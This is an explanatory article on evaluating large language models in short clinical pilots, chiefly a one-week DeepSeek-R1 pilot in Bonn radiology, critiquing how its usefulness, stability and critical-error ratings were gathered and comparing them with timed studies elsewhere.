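# Short clinical pilots of large language models: measuring usefulness, stability and critical errors

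## What is a short clinical pilot, and how was the one-week study in Bonn run?

A short clinical pilot is a study in which a small group of clinicians uses a new system in daily work for a few days or weeks, usually without a comparison group. Afterwards, the clinicians report whether the system helped, whether it kept running, and whether they saw mistakes that could have harmed a patient. Hospitals run such pilots before they decide whether to offer a system to everyone. The systems are now often large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

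University Hospital Bonn, in western Germany, ran a pilot of this kind for one week in July 2025. Twenty-two doctors in radiology, the specialty that reads X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, used a language model for writing tasks related to their work. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following April in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*. Most of the paper covers how a hospital can run such a model without patient data leaving the building. The appendices include the prompts and survey questions, so readers can check the basis for each number.

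### What a language model does

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about untreated prostate cancer that breaks off at "the PSA level is". PSA is a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer, and the model learns to rate "elevated" as more likely than "low". Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights or parameters, until the predictions improve. A user then types a request, called the prompt, and the model continues from there.

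This procedure does not check the next word against the patient. John Mongan, who chairs the AI committee of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), says in RSNA's *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of LLMs in Radiology* that when a patient resembles 99 out of 100 others, a model tends to fill in the blanks with what is plausible. Researchers use "hallucination" for a statement in the output that the source material does not support, and "omission" for clinically relevant information that the output leaves out. Omissions are harder to catch by reading because there is no odd sentence to notice.

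Current AI systems also sometimes give inconsistent outputs for identical or similar inputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Output consistency, meaning that the same input yields the same clinical content each time, is separate from system stability, meaning that the service stays available and responds without technical faults. A service can run all week without faults and still produce two different impressions of the same scan.

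### How a radiology report comes about

According to *The augmented radiologist*, a technologist usually acquires CT and MRI images, and a radiologist interprets them and writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* reviewed guidelines from six professional bodies and found that most recommend a similar order for reports: clinical information, findings, an answer to the clinical question, alternative diagnoses where needed, and a conclusion.

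Suppose a family doctor sends a smoker with a long-standing cough for a chest CT. The indication, at the top of the report, gives the cough, the smoking and the doctor's question, perhaps whether there is pneumonia. The findings describe the lungs, the lymph nodes and so on, including a solid 5 mm nodule. The last section answers the question by reporting no pneumonia, then notes the small nodule and suggests considering a repeat scan in twelve months. Radiologists call this section the impression or, in the Bonn paper, the conclusion.

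*How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,253 French physicians outside radiology. Of these, 81% said they always read the conclusion, also called the impression, against 37.5% for the findings, and 55.7% said they copy it word for word into their own records. The response rate was 7.4% and most respondents were under 35, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, if copying is anywhere near that common, a wrong sentence in an impression will often end up in a second document that no radiologist reads.

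A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, often drafts the preliminary report, and a senior radiologist then checks the images again and signs the final version. *Evaluation of radiology residents' reporting skills using large language models* compared residents' first versions with the versions that board-certified radiologists had finalised. Its six kinds of revision range from deleting an unimportant finding to adding a missed one or correcting the diagnosis. Yet in the French survey, 14.8% of physicians said they treat the preliminary report as the final one.

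### Other ways to test a model

The simplest test is a controlled benchmark, in which researchers run the model on a fixed set of cases outside patient care and compare its outputs with known or expert-judged answers. Several of the people behind the pilot had done this kind of work. The University of Bonn (2025) announced a study, with Sebastian Nowak as first author, that compared open-weights models (whose weights anyone can download) with OpenAI's GPT-4o at extracting findings from written chest X-ray reports. *Automatic structuring of radiology reports with on-premise open-source large language models* describes a similar test of a model on a local server, using 202 English and 197 German chest X-ray reports. Researchers need the total number of outputs to calculate an error rate, and a controlled benchmark provides it.

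Benchmarks and other tests run before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap". In a clinic, for example, dictated reports contain half-sentences, local abbreviations and missing details, and a doctor with a full worklist may read the output less carefully than a researcher would.

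In a reader study, doctors judge or use outputs on selected cases, often without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Truhn and Kather recommend a further step before live use, the silent study, in which the model works on current patients' cases but nobody on the ward sees its output. Researchers later compare its answers with signed reports or the minutes of case conferences.

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients, doctors or working days get the system. If reports go out faster in one group, the system is the likely reason, because nothing else should differ systematically between the groups.

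Unlike a benchmark, a short pilot tests a model on real cases with real users under ordinary pressure, but it usually lacks both an answer key and a comparison group. If a radiologist finishes early one day, the reason may be the model or a light workload, and a pilot without a comparison group cannot separate the two. A pilot also depends on its users to notice errors, since no one else checks the outputs.

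### Twenty-two doctors and one server

Of the 22 participants, 17 were residents, 3 were board-certified radiologists and 2 were senior attending radiologists. The paper's headline description of them as 22 radiologists is therefore a little generous, since a senior colleague would ordinarily correct a resident's drafts. Residents do much of the drafting, so they are the natural users of a drafting tool and are well placed to judge whether it saves them typing. They are less able to judge whether an impression has missed something that an experienced radiologist would have put first.

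In the Bonn study, the participating doctors worked as usual for seven days and opened the system whenever they thought it would help. Each doctor chose both the task and the report, and Nowak and colleagues do not describe how the chosen reports compared with the rest of the week's work. Nobody did the same tasks without the model for comparison.

The model was DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in January 2025. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the developers trained this behaviour on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the final answer. They rewarded the model for correct answers and left the reasoning itself unconstrained. An early version wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed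 English and Chinese in a single line of reasoning, so the developers added later training stages that rewarded keeping to one language and used reward models to score answers to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. A program has no comparable way to check whether an impression puts the right finding first, so success on mathematics, programming and logic problems is weak evidence of how well the model does this.

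The hospital could not run the model at full size. Its server had eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 in all. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,340 gigabytes, and even at one byte each they would not fit. The team therefore used quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits of precision. At half a byte per parameter, the model shrinks to about 336 gigabytes. The method they used, from *AWQ* (2023), rescales the parameters so that the small share that matter most lose less in the rounding. *AWQ* reports that models keep their general abilities. Published scores for the full-size DeepSeek-R1 still come from a slightly different version than the one the doctors in Bonn used, and the pilot did not compare the two.

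The team cut the server off from the internet and ran automated tests to confirm that it stayed cut off. By the time the paper appeared, the authors described their results as a snapshot of a past model.

### Ten templates

The chat page offered ten ready-made prompt templates, so participants did not have to write their own. Doctors selected a template with one click and pasted in a report or some notes.

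| Template | What it produces | Restrictions written into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Report correction and improvement | Numbered comments on a report, each with a quotation and the label "technical" or "stylistic" | Essential improvements only |
| Conclusion generation | An impression from the indication and the findings | Supplied text only; no speculation; no repeated measurements |
| Follow-up comparison | A new report from the previous one and the doctor's notes on changes | Anything absent from the notes counts as stable; placeholder for a missing date |
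| CT report structuring | A dictated chest and abdomen report, sorted under fixed headings | Original wording where possible; a "MISSING" flag for anything not dictated |
| ICD-10 coding | One to five diagnosis codes, each with a quotation and a reason | Only codes from a supplied list of 100; explicit diagnoses only |
| Simplification | A version of the report for the patient | No lost information; next steps only if the report contains them |
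| Guideline recommendation | A classification and a proposed next step | Summary of the guideline included; request for missing details |
| Email generation | An email from notes or an unfinished draft | Formal greeting; no text besides the email |
| Linguistic correction | The same text with spelling, grammar and punctuation put right | No change of meaning; doubtful names left alone |
| Translation | The text in a chosen language | No comments; doubtful abbreviations left alone |

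Many of the restrictions in the right-hand column help produce results that one might credit to the model. ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, contains more than 15,000 codes, and the authors point out that a language model working from memory may invent plausible codes that do not exist. Their template largely avoids this problem by listing 100 of the hospital's most common codes and forbidding any others. If the pilot produced few invented codes, a hospital that left out the list should not expect the same result.

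The guideline template works the same way. The paper's overview mentions three prompts, but the appendix contains four, one for each of four widely used schemes: CAD-RADS for narrowed coronary arteries, PI-RADS for suspected prostate cancer on MRI, Bosniak for kidney cysts, and the Fleischner Society's rules for small lung nodules. Each prompt includes a condensed version of the rules, so the model has to match the report to the right rule but does not have to recall the rules. The Fleischner prompt also adds its own assumption that a patient is low-risk if the report mentions no risk factors, unless the nodule looks suspicious or lies in the upper lobe.

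The smoker in the earlier example has a 5 mm nodule. Under the summary in the prompt, a solid nodule below 6 mm needs no routine follow-up in a low-risk patient, while a CT after twelve months is optional for a high-risk patient. If the doctor pastes in a report that leaves out the smoking, the model will recommend no follow-up. This output follows the prompt correctly, but a radiologist who knows the patient smokes may still call it a dangerous omission.

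Two other templates have similar assumptions built in. The follow-up template treats every old finding missing from the doctor's notes as unchanged. This saves a lot of typing, but a finding the doctor forgot to note can be reported as "unchanged". The CT template flags organs that the dictation skipped, which guards against invented normal findings. But when the dictation gives no details about technique, the template inserts a standard sentence that includes the statement that the patient received contrast medium. That sentence is presumably right for most CT scans of the chest and abdomen in that department. In the remaining cases, the unsupported statement would come from the people who wrote the template.

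The pilot therefore tested the model and the prompt templates together. This was reasonable, since the hospital was considering offering that combination. But the ratings do not transfer to the same model used without the templates, and a better model used with them would still be affected by the assumptions built into them.

Nowak and colleagues distinguish source-anchored tasks from open-ended generation. In a source-anchored task, such as translation or grammar correction, the output should contain only information from the supplied text. In open-ended generation, the model must add a judgement or a synthesis, and the standard example is writing an impression. The prompt for impressions requires the model to rely exclusively on the report text, but also to formulate independently and pick out what matters for the clinical question. This task is hard to anchor to the source because the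 findings do not indicate which of them matters most.

Some of the other templates are harder to classify. The authors count report correction among the source-anchored tasks, but under its prompt the model takes the role of an experienced radiologist and comments on medical correctness and completeness. The report itself does not contain the judgement that a finding is missing or a term is wrong. Translation and linguistic correction fit the definition far better, because they return the supplied text in another language or with its grammar repaired. The difference matters for interpreting the results, because report correction and impressions were the only two templates for which anyone reported several critical errors.

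The prompts in the appendix are evidently English translations, although the appendix introduces them as the exact texts from the study. In the CT template, the rule that extracted text must stay in German is followed by a stray note, signed "Assistant", saying that the prompt itself is now in English, as requested. Small changes in wording can alter a model's output, so a hospital that copied the English prompts would be running a slightly different study.

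### The questions afterwards

At the end of the week, participants filled in an online survey, a Google form in German. The first four questions covered work email address, position, years in radiology and specialisation. The same seven questions then followed for each of the ten templates, and once more for a use the participant had thought of themselves. With three technical and three closing questions, the form had 87 items. Many participants probably skipped much of it, since most did not use every template. The number who reported on errors ranged from two for translation to eighteen for report correction.

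The first of the seven questions was about need or potential, scored from 0 to 10, and a doctor could answer it without having used the template. The second was about how often the participant had used the template, with five possible answers (not at all, 1 to 5 times, 6 to 10, 11 to 20, or more than 20). These bands come closest to a denominator for errors, but they are coarse, since someone who tried a template once gave the same answer as someone who used it once every working day.

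The next item on the form was the quality of the results, from unusable to perfect, followed by the effort of correcting them. This last item measures the editing burden, which is the time and changes needed to make an output fit for use. A score of 10 means no effort at all, so the paper reports this item as ease of editing.

The fifth question asked for the potential time saving per result, on a scale from zero to "10 minutes or more". The scale had no negative values, so a doctor who lost three minutes checking a bad draft could enter nothing lower than zero, the same answer as a doctor who saved no time. The answers were estimates from memory and nobody timed the doctors, whereas the paper's discussion of diagnosis coding refers to "actual time savings".

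The last two questions covered errors. Participants reported no critical errors, one, or several, and could then describe any problem in their own words. These descriptions would be the best evidence in the study of what participants had in mind, but the paper does not include them. It also omits the results for the usage bands, the uses participants devised themselves, and the closing question on how far language models might improve their workflow.

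Participants rated the system's stability, speed and user-friendliness, again from 0 to 10. The form defined stability as the absence of technical issues, so this rating does not measure whether a second attempt would have given the same answer. The team also recorded technical data for each interaction and reported response times and load from the server's logs. These are the only measurements in the pilot that do not depend on anyone's memory.

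Nowak and colleagues report the ratings as medians and interquartile ranges. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of scores is even. The interquartile range runs from the value a quarter of the way along the sorted scores to the value three quarters of the way along, so it covers the middle half of the scores. For example, the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9 have a median of 7. Their quarter points fall between scores, and the team's software interpolated in such cases, which gives an interquartile range of 5.75 to 8.25.

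One very unhappy user barely changes a median or interquartile range, which is often a reason to prefer them to an average. In a small pilot, though, this can hide the person one would most like to hear from. A narrow range also doesn't show that many people agreed. Two scores, a 9 and a 10, have a median of 9.5 and an interquartile range of 9.25 to 9.75. After rounding, these match the paper's quality rating for translation, which is 9.5 with a range of 9.2 to 9.8.

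Participants were asked for an email address, so their answers were not anonymous when they were submitted. Eight of the paper's eleven authors work in the hospital's radiology department. There may have been good practical reasons for asking, such as sending reminders or preventing double entries, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone felt pressure. But a resident who has let a serious model error slip into a draft might hesitate to report it next to a work address, and might also judge a system built by colleagues more kindly. Both effects would make the system look better than it was, but their size is unknown.

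### What counted as a critical error

The paper defines a critical error in two ways. The methods section defines it as invented, missing or wrong content that could harm a patient if nobody corrected it before use. The note to the results table defines it as an output containing hallucinations, omissions or incorrect medical advice "requiring manual intervention".

The two definitions overlap but do not cover the same errors. Suppose the model writes an impression that calls a harmless liver cyst "unchanged", although the patient has never had a scan before, and the radiologist deletes the word. Under the table's wording, this output counts as a critical error because it contained a hallucination and someone had to step in. It probably does not count under the wording in the methods section, because the word would not have harmed the patient. The methods section's definition is better for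 a safety study because it ties the error to a possible injury, but it is harder to apply because the user has to imagine what would have happened without the correction.

The question on the printed form reads, in English translation, "How often did CRITICAL professional errors occur in the generated responses?" The capital letters are the form's only guidance on what counts as critical. Someone may have explained the term at a briefing, though the paper does not mention one. Otherwise, each of the 22 doctors decided alone how serious an error had to be, and a first-year resident and a senior attending may well have decided differently.

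The caption to the paper's error chart also misstates one of the survey answers. Participants who chose the highest category said that critical errors had occurred several times during the week. The caption describes this as "multiple critical errors per response" and adds that impressions were the only task where this happened. But the form did not ask how many errors any single response contained, so two bad impressions on different days would have led to the same answer as one impression with two errors.

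A study can avoid much of this through adjudication, in which experts other than the user judge the outputs, ideally by a fixed rule and without knowing where each output came from. Nowak and colleagues list the lack of adjudication as a limitation of their safety assessment. They collected reports of errors that users noticed, considered critical at the time, and remembered when the form arrived.

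### The conditions of approval

The team needed agreement from several hospital offices before the service could handle identifiable patient data, and some of the conditions directly affected what the pilot could measure.

The works council, the elected body representing employees in German workplaces, agreed to the pilot on condition that use remained voluntary and that nobody would collect usage statistics to monitor staff. Voluntary use is fair to employees, and most hospitals would want to introduce such a tool that way. However, doctors who expected nothing from a template could skip it and then had no basis for rating its output, so the quality ratings come from people who had some reason to try it.

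The ban on monitoring statistics makes it sensitive to publish who used what, and how often. As worded, it would not rule out publishing the total number of outputs per template for the whole group. The paper doesn't give these totals, but it does report 40 requests in the busiest hour, which was on the first day.

The data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days, so an expert panel reviewing the outputs later would have had to start within that time or arrange an exception in advance.

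The compliance department classed the hospital as a deployer under the European Union's AI Act, which distinguishes deployers, who use an AI system, from providers, who develop it or put it on the market. One of the duties it drew from this was a compulsory course in AI literacy, and the team allowed only people who had completed it to log in. The paper describes no exemption for the pilot, so the 22 participants had presumably taken the course.

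A course of this kind should make users more careful and so counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. Truhn and Kather describe this bias as already documented where AI systems make confident suggestions. Trained users may catch and report more errors than untrained ones, and may let fewer through into finished reports. The pilot cannot show how large the difference is, because every participant had presumably taken the same course.

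## Does usefulness as rated by clinicians match the time they save?

The doctors in Bonn scored the templates' usefulness out of ten and estimated the minutes saved, and the two measures rank the templates differently. The table gives the medians that Nowak and colleagues report, with the most widely used templates at the top. "Users" are the doctors who answered the question about errors for that template, whom Nowak and colleagues treat as having used it.

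| Template | Users | Potential (0–10) | Quality (0–10) | Ease of editing (0–10) | Estimated minutes saved per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report correction and improvement | 18 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Conclusion generation (impressions) | 16 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Linguistic correction | 13 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Guideline recommendation | 10 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| ICD-10 coding | 9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
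| Follow-up comparison | 7 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Simplification | 7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| CT report structuring | 5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Email generation | 5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Translation | 2 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Sixteen doctors tried the impression template and gave its drafts a median of 6.0 for quality, the lowest in the table, and 5.0 for ease of editing, the same as emails. Even so, the median estimate was three minutes saved per impression.

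Diagnosis coding shows the opposite pattern. It scored 9.0 for potential, 8.0 for quality and 9.0 for ease of editing, but saved only 3.5 minutes, because participants found that checking the suggested codes was hardly quicker than looking codes up themselves. A code is either right or wrong, so it rarely needs editing, but the doctor still has to check it against the report and often the classification as well. The ease-of-editing score does not measure that work.

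The 9.0 for potential is also hard to interpret, because the form combined the doctor's "need for or the potential of" a language model for the task in a single question. A doctor who dreads coding could give a 9 for need alone. According to the paper, the participants saw potential in coding that runs without anyone at the screen, which would be a different product from the one they tried.

Translation ranks first in the table for quality and minutes saved, and ties for first on ease of editing, based on ratings from two doctors. If only those two answered, both gave the highest possible score for ease of editing and chose "10 minutes or more".

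The paper's abstract lists report correction among the tasks with the highest utility ratings. In the table it has the third-lowest quality score and the lowest time saving, although more doctors used it than any other template. Generally, the more users a template had, the fewer minutes they thought it saved. This may be because small chores come up all day, so many doctors try the tool on them, but each use saves little time. Saving two and a half minutes ten times a day still adds up to more than saving ten minutes once a week. Working out which template saved a department the most time would require the unpublished answers about how often doctors used each one.

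### How the doctors arrived at their minutes

The doctors estimated from memory how many minutes they saved. They could have read "potential" in the question as the saving on a typical report, on a good day, or after the hospital had fixed annoying problems with the system.

The medians show that the people who estimated the minutes saved were not always the people who used the template. Estimates were in whole minutes, so the median of an odd number of estimates must be a whole number. Nine doctors used the coding template, yet its median saving is 3.5 minutes. Linguistic correction (13 users), follow-up reports (7), CT structuring (5) and emails (5) also had an odd number of users and a median that is not a whole number.

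Some users may have skipped the question. But only the question about quality began with "If used", so doctors who had never opened a template could still guess how much time it would save them. For the potential score, some almost certainly did. The potential scores for translation have a median of 9 and quartiles of 7 and 10. They must come from more than two answers, because the quartiles of two scores are always equally far from the median.

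The time saved also depends on what the doctor would have done otherwise. The median estimate for simplifying a text for patients was five minutes saved. A doctor who would have written the patient's version by hand may well save that much, but one who would never have written it spends an extra minute or two on a new service, which may still be worth having.

Finally, the form had no question about how long each task takes without help, so the estimates don't show what proportion of the time clinicians saved. Three minutes is 30% of a ten-minute task but 75% of a four-minute task.

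### Timing 23,960 radiographs at Northwestern

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) report times logged during live care at Northwestern University. They followed a model that drafts reports on radiographs (ordinary X-ray images) of every part of the body, across a 12-hospital system from November 2023 to April 2024.

The model differs from the one in Bonn in almost every respect. It drafts a complete report from the new X-ray, one earlier X-ray for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. Northwestern's researchers built it themselves and trained it on the institution's own data. It has about 211 million parameters, roughly one three-thousandth as many as DeepSeek-R1. The draft appeared within seconds of the examination in the reporting software the radiologists already used, so they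 didn't have to copy text into a chat window and wait.

That software also recorded how long each report took. The researchers compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists had reported using the draft to an equal number that the same radiologists had reported just before they first used the model. Both sets had the same split between chest and other X-rays. The researchers excluded every report that a trainee had helped to write, whereas most participants in Bonn were trainees.

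Radiologists took an average of 189.2 seconds per report without the draft and 159.8 seconds with it, a saving of 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%. These averages come from a statistical model that accounts for some radiologists being faster than others. The margin of error is ±21.5 seconds, so the true average saving could plausibly be from 8 to 51 seconds.

To check whether something else had changed between the two periods, the researchers looked at radiologists who did not have the model, using 10,897 radiographs from each period, and found no evidence that their times had changed. They also repeated the main analysis with each radiologist left out in turn. The saving stayed at about 30 seconds, so no single radiologist accounts for the result.

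Neither check addresses the fact that the draft was not assigned at random. If radiologists used it mainly when the X-ray looked straightforward, the assisted reports would have been quicker anyway. The mix of body parts was similar in both sets, which helps, but cases involving the same body part can still differ in difficulty. The paper calls for further experiments because of the lack of randomisation.

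To check whether the faster reports were worse, the researchers asked radiologists to rate a sample of 800 reports, half of them written with the model's draft, without knowing which were which or who had signed them. The two halves did not differ detectably in clinical accuracy, rated on a four-point scale (P = 0.41), or in text quality, though the latter result was closer to significance (P = 0.06). Of the 11,980 reports written before the model was introduced, 16 later needed a correction, compared with 17 of the 11,980 written with it.

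This is decent evidence against a large drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about rare, serious mistakes, because a sample of 800 could easily miss a few extra ones, and people only correct errors later if somebody has noticed them.

The number of words the radiologists added, deleted or replaced was a median of 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. The researchers nevertheless found no sign that the time saving was smaller for the other X-rays. Drafts that need heavy editing can evidently still save time, which is a reason not to treat the Bonn score for ease of editing as a measure of time saved.

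The total time saved is less certain than the average per report. The paper gives a saving of more than 63 hours over the study period and a fall from about 79 radiologist shifts to 67. Multiplying the average saving of 29.4 seconds by 11,980 reports gives about 98 hours, which is consistent with twelve fewer eight-hour shifts but not with 63 hours. The statistical model does not weight each radiologist by the number of X-rays they read, which may explain the difference.

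The study also looked at how soon a doctor hears about an emergency. For eleven weeks, software searched the drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that can be fatal, without showing its alerts to anyone. It flagged 24 of the 33 clinically significant cases. The flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while the radiologists called the ward after a median of 24.5 minutes. For these patients, the delay before anyone looks at the image matters far more than the half-minute saved on the report.

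Northwestern University's press release for the study, *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025), has a section headed "It doubled our efficiency". The average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, whereas doubling efficiency would have cut it to about 95. One radiologist may have become twice as fast, since individual changes varied, but the remark overstates the group's gain several times over. It came from people who had used the tool in daily work for months.

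A whole-minute scale like the one in Bonn could not have recorded the Northwestern result, because a doctor who saved 29 seconds would have had to choose 0 or 1 minutes. The lowest median in Bonn was 2.5 minutes.

### From findings to impression, with a stopwatch

Two other studies timed the step from the findings to the impression, which Bonn's doctors rated lowest. One used DeepSeek-R1, the same model as the pilot.

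Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, gave six radiologists the written findings of 500 brain MRI reports, without the images, and asked for the diagnoses. Each radiologist first worked alone, then repeated the task six weeks later with the model's suggested diagnoses and reasoning. The time per report fell from 61 to 53 seconds, or 13%. The share of reports with every diagnosis correct rose from 74.6% to 90.6%.

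The gain in accuracy is much more impressive than the gain in time. A doctor could reasonably rate this system 9 out of 10 for usefulness, for reasons that have little to do with the eight seconds saved. The same may be true of report correction in Bonn. Its purpose is to find mistakes, so a rating of 8.0 for potential is consistent with a saving of 2.5 minutes.

The eight-second saving also excludes the time spent waiting for the model. Wang and colleagues timed the radiologists separately from the computer, so the 53 seconds covers only reviewing a finished answer. In Bonn, the server typically took about 3 seconds to start responding and then produced 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a response of more than about 120 tokens takes longer than eight seconds, and a reasoning model can easily write more than that before it reaches its answer. A response that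 ran to the 4,096-token limit in the brain MRI study would take 2 minutes and 44 seconds at the same speed. The doctor can do something else in the meantime, and a hospital could prepare the drafts in advance, as Northwestern did. But a pilot in which doctors paste in a report and wait for the response will not produce the saving that the reader study measured.

Wang and colleagues estimate that saving eight seconds per case would free 33 hours a year for a radiologist in a busy department. That implies nearly 15,000 reports a year, or about 60 per working day. The saving would be smaller for radiologists who have fewer reports or must wait for each answer.

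The Bonn doctors' median estimate of three minutes saved is longer than the whole task took in the brain MRI study, where the six radiologists needed about one minute, without help, to read the findings and settle on the diagnoses. The tasks differ, though. A resident in Bonn may have had to write up a CT of the chest and abdomen with a dozen findings, in full sentences, and may have been slower than the radiologists. Saving three minutes is possible on such a report, but it looks high as the median over 16 doctors and a week of ordinary work.

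Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, measured radiologists' editing of impressions. They took T5, a much older and smaller language model, and trained it further on radiology reports from San Francisco. Five chest radiologists received 60 chest CT reports, again without the images. The model had written the impressions in 40 of the reports, and the other 20 had the original impressions by a specialist. The radiologists could change whatever they liked.

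Clinicians changed an average of 12.3 words in the model's impressions and 5.7 in the specialists' (P = 0.003). Editing an impression took 18.3 seconds if the model wrote it and 12.2 if a specialist did, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.13). The extra time came mostly from more unusual scans, such as those showing scarring of the lungs, where the model's impressions took 23.6 seconds to edit and the specialists' took 9.2. For emergencies, the model's impressions took no longer to edit than the specialists'.

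Radiologists, then, spend 12 seconds rewording an impression that an experienced colleague wrote. Some of this editing is a matter of taste, so they will also edit even a very good draft from a model. The 5.0 for ease of editing in Bonn has no such baseline. If the same doctors had rated a colleague's impressions, the median might have been 9 or 7, and the model's 5.0 would look much worse against a 9 than against a 7.

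Serapio and colleagues did not time anyone writing an impression from scratch, so their study cannot show whether a draft saves time. A draft that takes six seconds longer to edit than a colleague's may still be faster than writing the impression unaided. Huang, Zhu and Ni quote both timing results in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), a review of 101 studies, and rate the certainty of the evidence on workflow as very low.

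### Work before and around the report

Some of the other timed tasks are separate from writing the radiology report. One is choosing the protocol for a CT scan, meaning the settings, the part of the body and whether the patient needs contrast medium. In *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, one radiologist and one resident did this with and without a model's suggestions. With them, the radiologist's total time fell from 7,155 to 6,314 seconds, or 12%, and the resident's from 10,926 to 9,446 seconds, or 14%. These times were measured directly, but results from two people may not apply to other clinicians.

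Another preparatory job is reading the patient's records. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads*, writes that summaries by a language model cut clinicians' evaluation time by 17%, and that some health systems have seen gains of up to 40%. The 17% is believable because it is close to the measured savings elsewhere, but Yesil does not name the study, give the number of clinicians or say whether the figure came from a stopwatch, a software log or a questionnaire.

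Estimates of time saved should also count the time taken to produce the summary. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* describes a system that can summarise patients' charts with different models. With GPT-4o mini, a summary took 12.7 seconds but scored only 62% for completeness. With GPT-5-mini, completeness rose to 95.5% and the time to 221 seconds. Nearly four minutes is too long to wait for a summary, so the better model is only practical if it runs before the radiologist opens the case. The faster model leaves gaps, so the radiologist has to go back to the chart, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. The researchers projected that the time saved would bring in $19,525 to $70,942 of extra revenue per radiologist per year, but they left a pilot for future work.

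The largest measured saving comes from the smallest study. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience reported 30 cases in 27.9 minutes with an AI system's help and 42.9 minutes without it. That is a 35% reduction, but only half a minute per case. The reduction varied widely between cases, with the middle half ranging from about 20% to 50%. A clinician asked afterwards to name the typical saving could honestly give almost any figure in that range, depending on which cases came to mind.

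### Trust makes people faster

How much time a drafted report saves depends partly on how much the reader trusts it. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* quotes researchers saying that reading time rose for one radiologist, who stayed sceptical of the drafts throughout the study. The other readers tended to accept them. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* describes a test on 756 chest X-rays in which drafts cut reading time by about a quarter, and physicians became more accepting of them as the trial went on.

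Clinicians' trust in the drafts complicates any comparison of ratings with time, because it affects both. A radiologist who trusts the drafts will rate them highly and get through them quickly, so the rating and the time will agree whether or not the trust is deserved. A sceptical radiologist who takes longer may be wasting time, or may be the only one checking the drafts properly.

The brain MRI study gives a rough idea of the harm that trusting a model can do. With the model's help, the radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases, from wrong to right in 104 and from right to wrong in 24. Wang and colleagues suspect that the junior radiologists relied too much on the model when it confused one kind of bleeding around the brain with another. Measuring time alone would not distinguish those cases from the others.

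In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that programs that mark suspicious spots on a scan can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true marks from the false. The complaint is much the same as the one about diagnosis codes in Bonn, though these programs are not language models.

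### What the ratings are good for

The Bonn ratings are a poor measure of minutes saved, and a hospital would be mistaken to justify a purchase by multiplying them by its yearly number of reports. They are better for comparing templates with each other. A doctor who overestimates every saving, or who is kind to every system built by colleagues, does so for all ten templates, so much of the bias cancels out.

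The middle half of the quality scores runs from 4.8 to 7.0 for the impressions template and from 7.0 to 9.0 for linguistic correction, so about three quarters of the doctors gave impressions a 7 or less, and about three quarters gave linguistic correction a 7 or more. That is a clear difference for templates with 16 and 13 users. Only 22 doctors took part, so at least seven must have used both templates, and a difference in temperament between two separate groups cannot fully explain the gap. Publishing those doctors' scores for the two templates side by side would have made the comparison stronger.

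The same reasoning does not hold further down the table. Emails and CT structuring had five users each, so one changed answer could move either median by a point or more. Translation had two users, too few to rank it meaningfully.

Ratings can also reveal extra work that nobody thought to time. Although the coding template required the model to support every code with a quotation and a reason, participants reported that checking the codes used up most of the time saved. A log of working times might have shown that coding was no faster than before, but finding out why required asking the doctors.

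## What does stability mean, and which kind did the pilot measure?

The doctors in Bonn rated the system's stability at a median of 10.0 out of 10, with the middle half of their scores between 9.2 and 10.0. These scores are about technical faults, so they measure system stability, not output consistency. In the abstract, Nowak and colleagues write only that users rated the system stable, which a quick reader could take to include output consistency.

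### Two requests at a time

User-friendliness also scored well, with a median of 9.0. Speed had a lower median of 7.0, and the middle half of its scores ranged from 5.0 to 8.0. The server's logs help explain the lower score. The server took a median of 3.13 seconds to produce the first token, then wrote about 25 tokens a second. That first token was probably the start of the model's reasoning, not its answer, because serving software usually logs it that way. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens, the doctor waits about 40 more seconds for the answer to begin.

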